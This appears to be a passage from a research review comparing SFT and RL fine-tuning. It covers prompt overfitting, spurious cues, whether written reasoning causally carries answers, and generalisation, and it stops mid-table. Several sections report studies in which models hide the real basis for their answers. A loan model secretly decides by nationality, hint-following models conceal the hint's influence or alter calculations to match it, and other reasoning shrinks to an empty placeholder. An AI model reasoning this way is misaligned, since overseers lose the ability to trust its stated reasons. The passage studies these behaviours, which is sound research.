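In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. A prompt for the game might list the commands, such as "1 = up", and then show the grid. A model's answer can depend on a prompt like this in at least four ways.

| Kind of reliance | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to paraphrase | Reword the instruction but keep its meaning | Scores vary widely between wordings |
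| Dependence on the training instruction | Remove the instruction, or change what it asks for | The behaviour disappears, or carries on when it should change |
| Use of a cue that only correlates with the right answer | Build prompts in which the cue and the right answer come apart | The answer follows the cue |
| Attribution to prompt tokens | Estimate how much each token contributes to the output | None on its own, because it depends on how the model uses the tokens |

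A model that ignores the instruction gets a perfect result on paraphrases, since rewording doesn't affect it, but it fails when the instruction changes in meaning. Steady scores across paraphrases therefore don't show that a model follows instructions.

### What a fixed prompt leaves open

Many training runs use one instruction for every example. Write each prompt as an instruction $c$ followed by a problem $s$. If $c$ is always the same text $c_0$, the SFT loss and the RL objective both depend only on $\pi_\theta(y \mid c_0, s)$. Neither puts any direct constraint on what the model does after a different instruction, so at least three solutions fit the training equally well:

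- The model reads the instruction and follows it.
- The model ignores the instruction and always gives the trained response.
- The model gives the trained response when it recognises $c_0$, and otherwise behaves as it did before training.

Suppose a model is always trained to play a game with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and a test prompt replaces them with numbers. The model prints "1" if it follows the new instructions and "up" if it ignores them. If its learned behaviour depends on the wording of the training prompt, it may play as badly as it did before training.

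A trained behaviour can look absent if it depends on the training prompt. Researchers who test the model only with other prompts see the original behaviour and may conclude that the training failed, although the training prompt would still produce the new behaviour. This can also distort a comparison between SFT and RL if researchers test only one model with its training prompt. A fair test includes both models with their training prompts, without them, and with several other prompts.

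The argument applies to both training signals, but in RL the instruction also affects which responses the model samples, and so which ones can earn a reward. Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 30,000 mathematics problems under five instructions, which asked the model to reason, plan, write code, recall knowledge or use examples before answering. Each trained model wrote in a recognisably different style. Half of the reward was for using the requested format, so the instruction wasn't the only cause of these differences. Average accuracy over five tests ranged from 44.0% to 47.6%, compared with 45.4% for a model trained with no such instruction.

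### SFT with fixed and varied commands

Earlier experiments, covered in a later section, found that SFT models fail when the rules of a task change. To find out why, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban with the usual four direction words. In the test prompts, they replaced these words with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols but kept the puzzles equally hard.

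Models trained by SFT on answers alone solved over 90% of puzzles with the original commands and none with the renamed ones. To test whether the models had memorised puzzles instead of learning to play, Lin and colleagues used a "fake environment", in which the prompt specifies numbers as the commands but the scoring program accepts only the old direction words. The models succeeded there about as often as on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzles but kept using the old commands.

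The researchers also tracked how often the models used a permitted command as training progressed. Under the new instructions, the models mostly used one at first, but the rate fell quickly. The models could therefore follow such instructions at the start, and SFT with a fixed prompt taught them to stop.

Lin and colleagues addressed this by varying the prompt. For each training example, they drew four random words, told the model which direction each one stood for, and used those words in the answer. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for Qwen and then for Llama.

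| Training | Original commands | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 93 / 90 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 / 91 | 92 / 89 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 85 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 100 / 99 | 73 / 32 | 80 / 43 | 22 / 21 | 3 / 32 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied commands | 100 / 99 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 0 / 0 |
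| Short SFT, then GRPO | 90 / 43 | 76 / 18 | 69 / 28 | 55 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

With varied commands, SFT on answers alone reached 84% to 92% success under the new names. The training signal was the same in both cases, so it alone can't have caused the original failure.

A second task, a card game, shows that varied prompts can teach a model to read an instruction without teaching it the arithmetic the instruction requires. Players combine four cards into a formula that equals 24, and in the fixed training prompt the jack, queen and king all count as 10. When the test prompt changed their value to 5, Llama's success rate after SFT on answers fell from 71% to zero. Varying the card values in training raised it to 64%. But when the face cards counted as 12, the success rate was only 10%, because the training problems contained no numbers that large.

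Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can match or exceed RL with the right data. Their best SFT models do outscore the RL models on most tests, but the comparison favours SFT in several ways. They trained some SFT models but no RL models with varied commands. The reasoning that the SFT models imitated came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with RL on the same tasks, so they were partly copying the results of RL. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint of each run by its average score on the reported tests.

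The RL models write out their reasoning, so the closest comparison is with SFT on reasoning under fixed commands. For Qwen, the two methods perform about equally well on letters and numbers, but RL performs much better on symbols. The Llama RL model learned the task poorly, but it kept 42% of its original success rate with letters and 65% with numbers, compared with 32% and 43% for SFT. In the fake environment, the Llama SFT model solved 32% of puzzles by using the old commands, contrary to the instruction, while the RL model solved none that way. RL may therefore cause less reliance on fixed commands than SFT, but the evidence comes from one run per method, and the RL runs began with ten steps of SFT.

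### Paraphrases before and after SFT

Renaming a command changes what the model should print. In August 2026, Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested SFT on rewordings that leave the correct output unchanged. The task was to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi trained each model with a single fixed instruction, then tested it with ten paraphrases that didn't appear in training. The measure of sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores:

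$$S(\theta) = \operatorname{Std}_{k}\, M(\theta, I_k)$$

Here $M(\theta, I_k)$ is the nDCG@10 score of the model with weights $\theta$ under paraphrase $I_k$. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. Choi ran the experiment with a short training instruction and with a longer one that defines relevance in detail.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT, short instruction | After SFT, detailed instruction |
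|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

In the two smaller Qwen models, SFT cut sensitivity to wording by 54% to 71%, mostly by raising scores on the wordings that had worked worst. With the short training instruction, the lowest of the ten scores for the 1.7B model rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while the highest rose only from 0.48 to 0.55.

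The 8B model was already steady, and neither of its changes is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two training instructions is. The detailed instruction left the model more sensitive than the other did in all three random seeds, and a third instruction gave a similar result. Gemma showed a weaker difference in the same direction and Mistral showed none, so model size alone doesn't determine whether the difference appears.

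Choi's results are compatible with either better understanding of instructions or less attention to them. All ten of Choi's paraphrases ask for the same judgement, so a model that ignored the instruction would have a sensitivity of zero. The results therefore need not conflict with those of Lin and colleagues, who found that a fixed prompt made SFT models fail completely under new instructions. A prompt that reversed the meaning of the two labels could distinguish better understanding from less attention.

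The scoring method can also change the conclusion. Choi tested Qwen3-8B on a product-search task. When the model wrote its answer freely, SFT appeared to raise sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels, sensitivity fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with one instruction and rose slightly to 0.0138 with the other. Average accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and over 99% of the free answers were valid labels. A comparison between SFT and RL models could therefore depend on how researchers score the answers.

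### RL on a single prompt format

*Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) reports an early RL result from much smaller models. It used PPO to train them as agents in two text environments, one about moving through a grid and one about household tasks. The main models were two versions of Flan-T5, with 78 and 780 million parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion.

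The researchers wrote the same information in four formats. The original listed the possible actions, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. The others changed the order, added tags like those in a web page, or turned everything into ordinary prose. After training on the original format alone, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in over 90% of household tasks in that format, up from at most 45% before training. Switching to another format lowered success by around 30% in the worst cases. Training on all four formats made success rates more even across formats but lowered the highest rate.

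Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting, and they looked for its source in the models' internal representations of the prompts. The 78M model grouped prompts by format rather than content. Prompts in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 even when they described different situations, compared with only 0.38 for prompts that described the same situation in different formats.

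This grouping existed before RL. The two similarities were 0.992 and 0.376 before training, and 0.991 and 0.382 after it. Training on all four formats also left them almost unchanged. More plausibly, RL attached the new behaviour to one region of an existing layout, so prompts in other regions only partly triggered it. The untrained models' success also varied between formats, so RL didn't cause all of the variation that remained after training.

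To change the layout, the researchers added a contrastive loss to PPO. Let $z_i(s)$ be the model's representation of situation $s$ in format $i$, and let $s'$ be a different situation. The added loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ \|z_i(s) - z_j(s)\|^2 - \|z_i(s) - z_i(s')\|^2 + 1\big)$$

The loss is zero only when two versions of the same situation are closer together, by at least 1, than two different situations in the same format. PPO still trained only on the original format, and the other three formats appeared only in the contrastive loss.

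In the 78M model, this raised the similarity between formats from 0.38 to 0.81. On household tasks in a fifth format, which no model had seen in training, the contrastive models succeeded 92%, 86% and 76% of the time, from the smallest to the largest, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% for models trained with PPO on all four formats. Both groups were trained on the same four formats, so exposure alone doesn't explain the gain. The contrastive loss also helped a model answer questions about the environment. With this loss, the model's accuracy at counting objects was 52%, compared with 13% after PPO on one format.

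This is fairly good evidence that representations organised by format contribute to prompt overfitting, because the researchers changed the representations and performance on a new format improved. The study has no SFT runs, so it doesn't show that the problem is specific to RL, and SFT on a single format might leave the same problem.

### Taking the instructions away

A more recent RL model was far less dependent on its training prompt. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) used Dr.GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B to complete computer tasks without using more access than each task requires. For instance, an agent that has to read one bug report shouldn't edit files or open unrelated records. The reward combined task success with penalties for excess access, and the run included no SFT.

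The training prompt described the environment at length and reminded the model to limit its access. Tu and Tu tested the base and trained models with the full prompt, with the same prompt minus the reminders, and with a short one-line prompt. Each condition covered 1,648 attempts at 206 tasks. An attempt counts as a safe success if the agent completes the task on sufficient evidence, leaves everything in the right state and uses no more access than the task requires.

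| Prompt | Base, safe success | Trained, safe success | Trained, success with excess access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 61.65% | 97.63% | 0.73% |
| Without the reminders | 60.92% | 97.63% | 0.97% |
| One line | 57.95% | 97.39% | 1.46% |

With the one-line prompt, safe success fell by 0.24 percentage points for the trained model and 3.70 for the base model. Tu and Tu conclude that the trained model has internalised the behaviour. The evidence supports them for tasks of this kind, but the last column shows that the number of tasks the trained model completed with excess access doubled, from about 12 to 24. Safe success barely fell because the model also completed slightly more tasks overall. The safe success figure therefore largely hides the increase in excess access, the behaviour that the reminders were about, although the rate remained low.

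The short prompt left out useful instructions about the interface as well as the reminders, so the base model's larger loss doesn't measure only its dependence on the reminders. The ablation covers only the best of three training runs, which reached 97.63% on these tasks with the full prompt, while the other two reached about 86%. The tools and the form of the tasks stayed the same, whereas Aissi and colleagues changed the layout of the information, which may be one reason their models lost more.

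On an unfamiliar test, the effect of training appeared only when the prompt asked for restraint. ToolPrivBench offers an agent a tool with ordinary access and one with higher access, and either can complete the task. With the default prompt, the base model chose unnecessary access in 45.2% of 544 scenarios and the trained model in 45.0%. With a prompt that asked for restraint, the rates fell to 41.2% for the base model and 37.9% for the trained model.

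Tu and Tu suggest that the model applies what it learned by default in a familiar interface but needs an explicit instruction in an unfamiliar one. This explanation fits a behaviour tied to its prompt, but the gap under the second prompt is only 18 scenarios. RL might also have made the model better at following instructions in general. After 400 further training steps, half of them on tasks styled after the benchmark, the rate was 38.1% with the default prompt and 26.7% with the request for restraint. More varied training therefore improved the default behaviour, but the instruction still made a large difference.

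### Cues that happen to match the answer

A prompt can also contain a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt had a certain target property and negative text if it didn't. In one task, the target property was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the misleading cue was the word "review" before the rating.

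If the cue and the target always occur together, the model can't learn from the reward which one matters. Cruz and colleagues therefore tested the trained models on prompts that contained only one of the two. They also varied $p$, the share of training prompts that contained the cue without the target and so provided evidence against the cue.

Before training, the researchers measured how easily a classifier could detect each property in the model's activations. They used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the property's labels using such a classifier, so a lower number means the property is easier to detect. When $p$ was zero, models tended to use whichever property was easier to detect. The harder the target was to detect, the more evidence the models needed before they stopped following the cue. Counterexamples made up 1% of the training data in one successful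 case, 5% in the rating task, and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces.

Lovering and colleagues had earlier found the same two tendencies in SFT, so a preference for easily detected cues doesn't seem specific to either training signal. Cruz and colleagues trained no SFT models, however, so this comparison is between separate studies. They also excluded RL runs that failed on prompts with neither property. In the task with spaces, large amounts of evidence led the model to write negative text even when the target was present. This problem was much smaller in the SFT study, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that RL may be less likely to reach the best solution.

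Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and KTO, but not online RL, on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. KTO is a preference-optimisation method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of from compared pairs. Each training set had a deliberate flaw in 10% or 90% of its examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at each level.

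| Task and flaw | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: all answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
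| Questions on a passage: the answer is never in the first 30% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage: the preferred response is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is more robust in mathematics and that SFT is stronger on questions about a passage. Those conclusions mostly describe the level of accuracy, which differs between methods even when only 10% of the data have the flaw. The change in accuracy as that share rises from 10% to 90% is a better measure of reliance on the flaw, and it leads to a different conclusion. Irrelevant words and dates hardly harmed any method. The last two flaws caused the large losses, and SFT lost the most from both.

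Most of these flaws are in the training answers. The only cue in the prompt is the position of the answer within the passage, where SFT lost 11.9 points, KTO 1.2 and DPO 0.4. SFT may be more likely to teach a model such a cue, but it also involved much more training, with three passes through the data, compared with one for the other methods, at a learning rate four to seven times as high. Without scores for the original models, it is hard to tell whether DPO is less likely to teach the cue or simply changed the model less.

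The strongest evidence on how online RL affects models' reliance on cues in the prompt is still the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, in which the final RL stage made models react more strongly to a suggested answer than they had after DPO.

### Attribution to the prompt

All the tests so far change the prompt. Attribution instead estimates how much each token contributed to the output on a single prompt. Integrated gradients, which the section on circuits introduced for activations, also works on tokens. Let $f$ be the probability of the model's chosen output, $e_i$ the vector that represents token $i$, and $e'_i$ a neutral reference vector, often zero. The attribution of token $i$ is

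$$A_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The attributions of all the tokens add up to the difference between the output on the actual prompt and the output on the reference. Researchers can therefore add up the attributions of the tokens in an instruction and report the instruction's share of the total.

A large share of the attribution can be a good or a bad sign. Suppose $u$ stands for the instruction and $s$ for the Sokoban grid, each with a value of 0 at the reference and 1 in the actual prompt. A model that needs both to choose its move might output $us$. Along the straight path from the reference to the prompt, the gradient with respect to each value rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so the instruction and the grid each get half of the attribution.

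This result could come from a model that uses "1 = up" to decide what to print, as a user wants, or from one in which the template triggers a fixed behaviour learned in training. A small share of attribution is harmless for tags and line breaks, but a model that gives no weight to the list of commands will fail when the commands change. To interpret an attribution, researchers need to know which tokens it falls on and what happens when the meaning of those tokens changes.

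Aissi and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the 78M model in the household environment. Before RL, the inventory had the most influence in the reordered format, while the list of possible actions had the most in the original and tagged formats. After RL on the original format, the goal mattered more than the possible actions in that format, but the pattern still differed between formats. Training on all four formats didn't remove the differences. The contrastive loss made the patterns more alike, and models trained with it also succeeded more consistently. This suggests that similar attributions are associated with robustness to format, although the study doesn't show that one causes the other.

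None of the studies discussed here applies one attribution method to an SFT model and an RL model that behave alike, so there is no direct evidence on whether the two draw on different parts of the prompt. Such a study would need to use the same reference vectors and the same output token for both models. It should compare shares rather than totals, because a more confident model has more probability to divide among the prompt tokens. It would also need the base model's attributions and several reruns, since the patterns Aissi and colleagues found differed between prompt formats even before training.

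A model that reasons in writing produces hundreds of tokens before it states its answer, and much of the prompt's influence may reach the answer through those tokens. Attribution from the final answer directly to the prompt would miss this indirect influence. If an RL model writes longer reasoning than an SFT model, it could appear to rely less on the prompt for this reason alone.

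## Whether the written reasoning carries the answer

The prompt can influence an answer through the written reasoning only if the model uses what it has written. Two models may write nearly the same solution and give the same answer, even though one of them would have given that answer without writing the solution. To detect this difference, researchers have to alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, because comparing the texts can't reveal it.

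### Dependence and sufficiency

Reasoning is causally important if changing it changes the answer. It is sufficient if a reader can reach the answer from the reasoning alone.

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 6. The model might compute 102 internally while it reads the question, and then write "10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42, now add them". This reasoning is sufficient, because a reader can get 102 from it, but it isn't causally important, because the model would have given the same answer without it. A second model might write only "split the first number and add the parts", and need that reminder to answer correctly, even though a reader couldn't work out 102 from it.

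Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned both properties into measurements. For the first, they cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

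where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. If $p_k$ is 0.95 from the first token onwards, CIR is 0. If it is 0.10 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the second half, CIR is about 0.22 with natural logarithms, where the maximum is 0.69.

To measure sufficiency of reasoning (SR), Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears word for word in the reasoning. They then ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question in view and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise, so wrong reasoning can score 1, as can reasoning that only copies out the question. They describe SR as permissive for reasons like these, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

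A low CIR is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues take a value near zero to mean that the model has effectively chosen its answer before reasoning. But CIR is also zero if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.3 both before and after reasoning. A model may also use reasoning that it doesn't need, so deleting text and inserting false text can give different results. In the first example above, deleting "7 × 6 is 42" leaves the answer at 102, but changing the 42 to 52 might produce 112.

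### Rewarding only the answer

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 kinds of puzzle, including rotating a matrix, small sudokus and simple geometry. They trained a separate model for each kind, on 20,000 examples, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. RL generally improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR finished below 0.1.

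Tasks that started with high scores tended to finish with high scores. The rank correlation between starting and final values was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Both measures rose reliably only where RL had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks.

The researchers suspected that many of these puzzles don't require written reasoning, so they trained further models to answer immediately, with everything else unchanged. On tasks where the reasoning models had finished with both CIR and SR below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning models were 18 points ahead. This is good support for taking low scores as a sign that the reasoning did little, because the comparison doesn't rely on truncating text or on a second model's judgement.

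The reasoning on such tasks often shrank to a vague plan. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, reduced it to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt. An outcome reward does not penalise this as long as the answer is right.

On the hardest level of MATH problems, by contrast, RL raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain is 45 points, so the 50-point mark isn't a sharp boundary. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also finished with higher SR on more of the puzzles. RL on outcomes therefore doesn't always leave the written reasoning unused, but it seems to when the model can improve without it.

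### A few demonstrations before RL

Yu and colleagues next took eight puzzles on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions, and used SFT to train Qwen on the reasoning but not the final answers. They then continued training from that checkpoint with GRPO. The table gives approximate values at the end of RL.

| Demonstrations before RL | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
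| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without demonstrations and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Two to eight examples can't have taught the model much about the puzzles, so SFT probably gave it a habit of working through concrete steps, which RL then reinforced because those steps led to correct answers.

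This doesn't show that SFT as a training signal produces reasoning that matters. o3-mini was instructed to write steps that a verifier could follow to the same answer, which is almost a description of SR. Demonstrations of vague reasoning might have had the opposite effect. Every model in the table also went through RL, so the table compares RL with and without prior SFT on another model's text.

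RL can produce the same improvement if the reward targets it. When Yu and colleagues added CIR or SR to the reward, without using demonstrations, both measures generally rose and accuracy stayed about the same. SR still rose under a stricter version that first removes paraphrases of the question. But the reasoning an answer depends on can still be poor. One model trained with the CIR reward was asked for the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557.

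### Misleading cues and altered memories

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, put false text in instead of cutting text out. They studied reasoning models on questions that each model had answered correctly, and used two kinds of interference:

- They added a sentence to the model's own reasoning, such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B", and counted how often the model switched to B.
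- They used SFT to make the model memorise a wrong answer to that particular question, let it reason as usual, and counted how often it gave the memorised answer.

After the second change, the models gave the planted answer to between 87.5% and 97.5% of the multiple-choice questions, depending on the subject, when they had to answer without reasoning.

Both kinds of interference, the cue and the planted memory, changed some answers in every model. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and memory both contribute to an answer, and that reasoning is more dominant in RL-trained models than in distilled ones, which were trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's responses. On 400 questions with free-form answers, the cue changed 56% and 64% of the answers of two distilled models, compared with 35% and 18% for two models that the researchers class as RL-trained. The planted memory succeeded in 32% and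 29% of cases for the distilled models, and 9.5% and 14.5% for the other two.

One problem with this comparison is that Wang and colleagues count all their Qwen3 models as RL-trained. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only the flagship models went through the full four-stage process that includes RL, and the developers distilled the "lightweight" models from larger ones. Some of the supposed difference between RL and distillation may therefore be a difference between two kinds of distillation, or between model families.

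The other problem is that a low score on the cue test has two possible explanations. Wang and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the original reasoning, which is plausible for a model that has just worked out the answer. But a model that never used its reasoning would also ignore a false sentence in it and score zero.

In a more controlled experiment, researchers started from the same checkpoints and trained two distilled models further on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions, using either GRPO or SFT on the correct answers without reasoning. They then planted one wrong answer in memory and a different one in the reasoning, so that the two competed. The table gives percentages.

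| Starting model | Further training | Follows the cue | Gives the planted memory | Accuracy before interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | None | 37.8 | 38.1 | 72.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | SFT | 39.2 | 31.1 | 78.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | GRPO | 25.9 | 26.2 | 86.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | None | 76.2 | 5.9 | 76.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | SFT | 73.5 | 7.3 | 75.8 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 35.6 | 23.1 | 93.2 |

GRPO made both models harder to mislead overall, but it didn't clearly make them rely less on memory and more on reasoning. In the Llama model, memory accounted for half of the successful interference both before and after GRPO, while SFT lowered its share to 44%. In the Qwen model, the planted memory misled the model about four times as often after GRPO as before, and its share rose from 7% to 39%. On these figures, RL made the Qwen model rely less on a sentence in its reasoning and more on what it had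 memorised, which is the opposite of the paper's general claim.

The models also differ in accuracy, and SFT on bare answers is a poor substitute for SFT on written reasoning, so even this experiment compares two recipes more than two training signals. In line with the broader claim, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that RL with verifiable rewards reduces reliance on spurious features, and that distilled models rely on them more, even after a later stage of RL. If distillation does have such a lasting effect, it may come from the teacher's text rather than the SFT loss.

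Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of each attention head in one distilled model, R1-Llama-8B, and selected the 5% of heads that best predicted whether the interference would succeed. In cases where the planted memory had determined the answer, replacing those heads' activations with ones from the unaltered model restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for random heads. They conclude that these heads control the choice between reasoning and memory. But the heads might simply carry the planted answer, in which case replacing their activations would also remove it. They did not run a matching test on an RL-trained model.

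### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Planted memories sometimes shaped the reasoning as well as the answer. Wang and colleagues taught a model a wrong answer about where in the cell the Krebs cycle takes place, and the model then wrote several paragraphs arguing for that location. They call this post-hoc explanation and found it more often in distilled models. The answer can still depend on this reasoning if the memory first influences the reasoning and the model then draws its conclusion from it.

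A preliminary experiment on loan decisions shows that written reasoning can omit the basis for an answer after RL. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason about applicants and approve or reject them, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, about 99.5% of its decisions on new applications followed nationality, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned the applicant's nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before RL, usually while restating the application.

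The reasoning still changed. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090 a year. The model wrote that the Canadian's deficit was too small to be a major concern, but that the American's risk of default was relatively high.

To find out whether the decision came from the reasoning or directly from the prompt, the researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning the same and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, so most of nationality's effect came through the reasoning. A reader could often predict the decision from the reasoning, because many of these texts ended with something like "likely to repay the loan on time". The reasoning was largely causally important and sufficient, but it didn't show that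 the decision depended on nationality.

A commenter on the write-up argued that this dependence is fragile. In the commenter's view, the model decides from the nationality before it writes anything, and the reasoning is a convenient place to store the decision. Reading the decision back from the reasoning works only while the reasoning is reliable, whereas the word "Canadian" in the prompt is always reliable. With longer training, more varied tasks or some noise in the reasoning, the model should learn to use that word directly, and the 85% should fall.

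Some follow-up results fit the idea of a stored decision. When the model could add to the frozen reasoning before deciding, 75% of the decisions stayed the same. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and had the model rewrite it, about 37% stayed the same. The prompt therefore keeps influencing the text as the model writes, and no single early sentence determines the outcome.

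Nobody has tested the prediction about longer training, and longer training alone may not be enough. When 99.5% of decisions are right, nearly all the responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward for their decision, so the reward differences that drive the update almost disappear. Noise that made the reasoning unreliable would bring those differences back. The objection is therefore stronger as a warning about other training conditions than as a prediction about this run. The experiment has no SFT arm, so it can't show whether a model that learned the same rule from examples would store its decision the same way.

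### Hints across one training pipeline

Whether a model admits to using a cue is a separate question from whether its reasoning carries the answer. A case study by Dhoot measured the first at four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, taken after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RL with verifiable rewards. The cue was a wrong answer planted in a block of fake metadata in the prompt. For each checkpoint, Dhoot collected 20 responses to each of 100 questions and had another model judge whether the response gave the planted answer and, if so, whether the reasoning hid the cue's influence.

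The pretrained model followed the hint in about one response in ten. The rate nearly doubled after SFT, fell slightly after DPO and was lowest after RL. Among responses that followed the hint, the SFT model hid its influence 43% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. Concealment rose above 50% after DPO and barely changed after RL. (The pretrained model had the highest rate, but mostly because its responses rambled or repeated the question.)

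The reasoning also changed. In about half of the SFT model's responses that followed the hint, the model worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and then switched to the planted answer. The DPO model often altered a constant or dropped a minus sign so that the calculation produced the planted answer.

The rise in concealment is somewhat hard to interpret because the rate covers only responses that followed the hint. Suppose 20 responses in 100 follow it, of which 9 hide this and 11 admit it. If later training stops 3 of those 11 from following the hint, concealment rises from 45% (9 of 20) to 53% (9 of 17), although no response has switched from admitting to hiding. The altered calculations after DPO suggest that this doesn't fully explain the rise.

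The low rate of hint-following after RL seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues, who found that the RL stage made OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models react more strongly to a suggested answer. The models and cues differ, and written reasoning may also matter. Dhoot compared responses with reasoning to immediate answers. Reasoning lowered the measured rate of unfaithful behaviour by 0.11 after SFT and 0.13 after RL. It raised the rate by 0.02 after DPO, but that increase isn't statistically significant, so it gives little support to Dhoot's claim that reasoning made the DPO model follow hints more.

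Dhoot presents the results as a study of a single lineage. As in the pipelines that Gupta and colleagues studied, each stage continued from the one before, so comparing the checkpoints can't isolate the effect of the training signal. Isolating it would require a second branch from the DPO checkpoint, trained with SFT on the model's own correct responses to the problems that the RL stage used.

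## Robustness to new rules, tasks and domains

Researchers often say that RL generalises better than SFT, but they use "generalises" for three different outcomes. A model trained on a card game may cope with a changed rule, such as new values for the face cards, which tests whether it reads its instructions. It may become better than the base model at something else, such as chemistry questions (transfer). Or it may only keep the abilities it had before training (retention). A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so an average score across all three can be hard to interpret.

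### New rules for a card game and a city walk

The best-known evidence comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the card game, which Lin and colleagues later used, the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It is trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and tested with relative ones, such as "slightly left". The prompt always states the current rule.

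Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows results under the new rules as percentages. The card game figures are success rates, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right.

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
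|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
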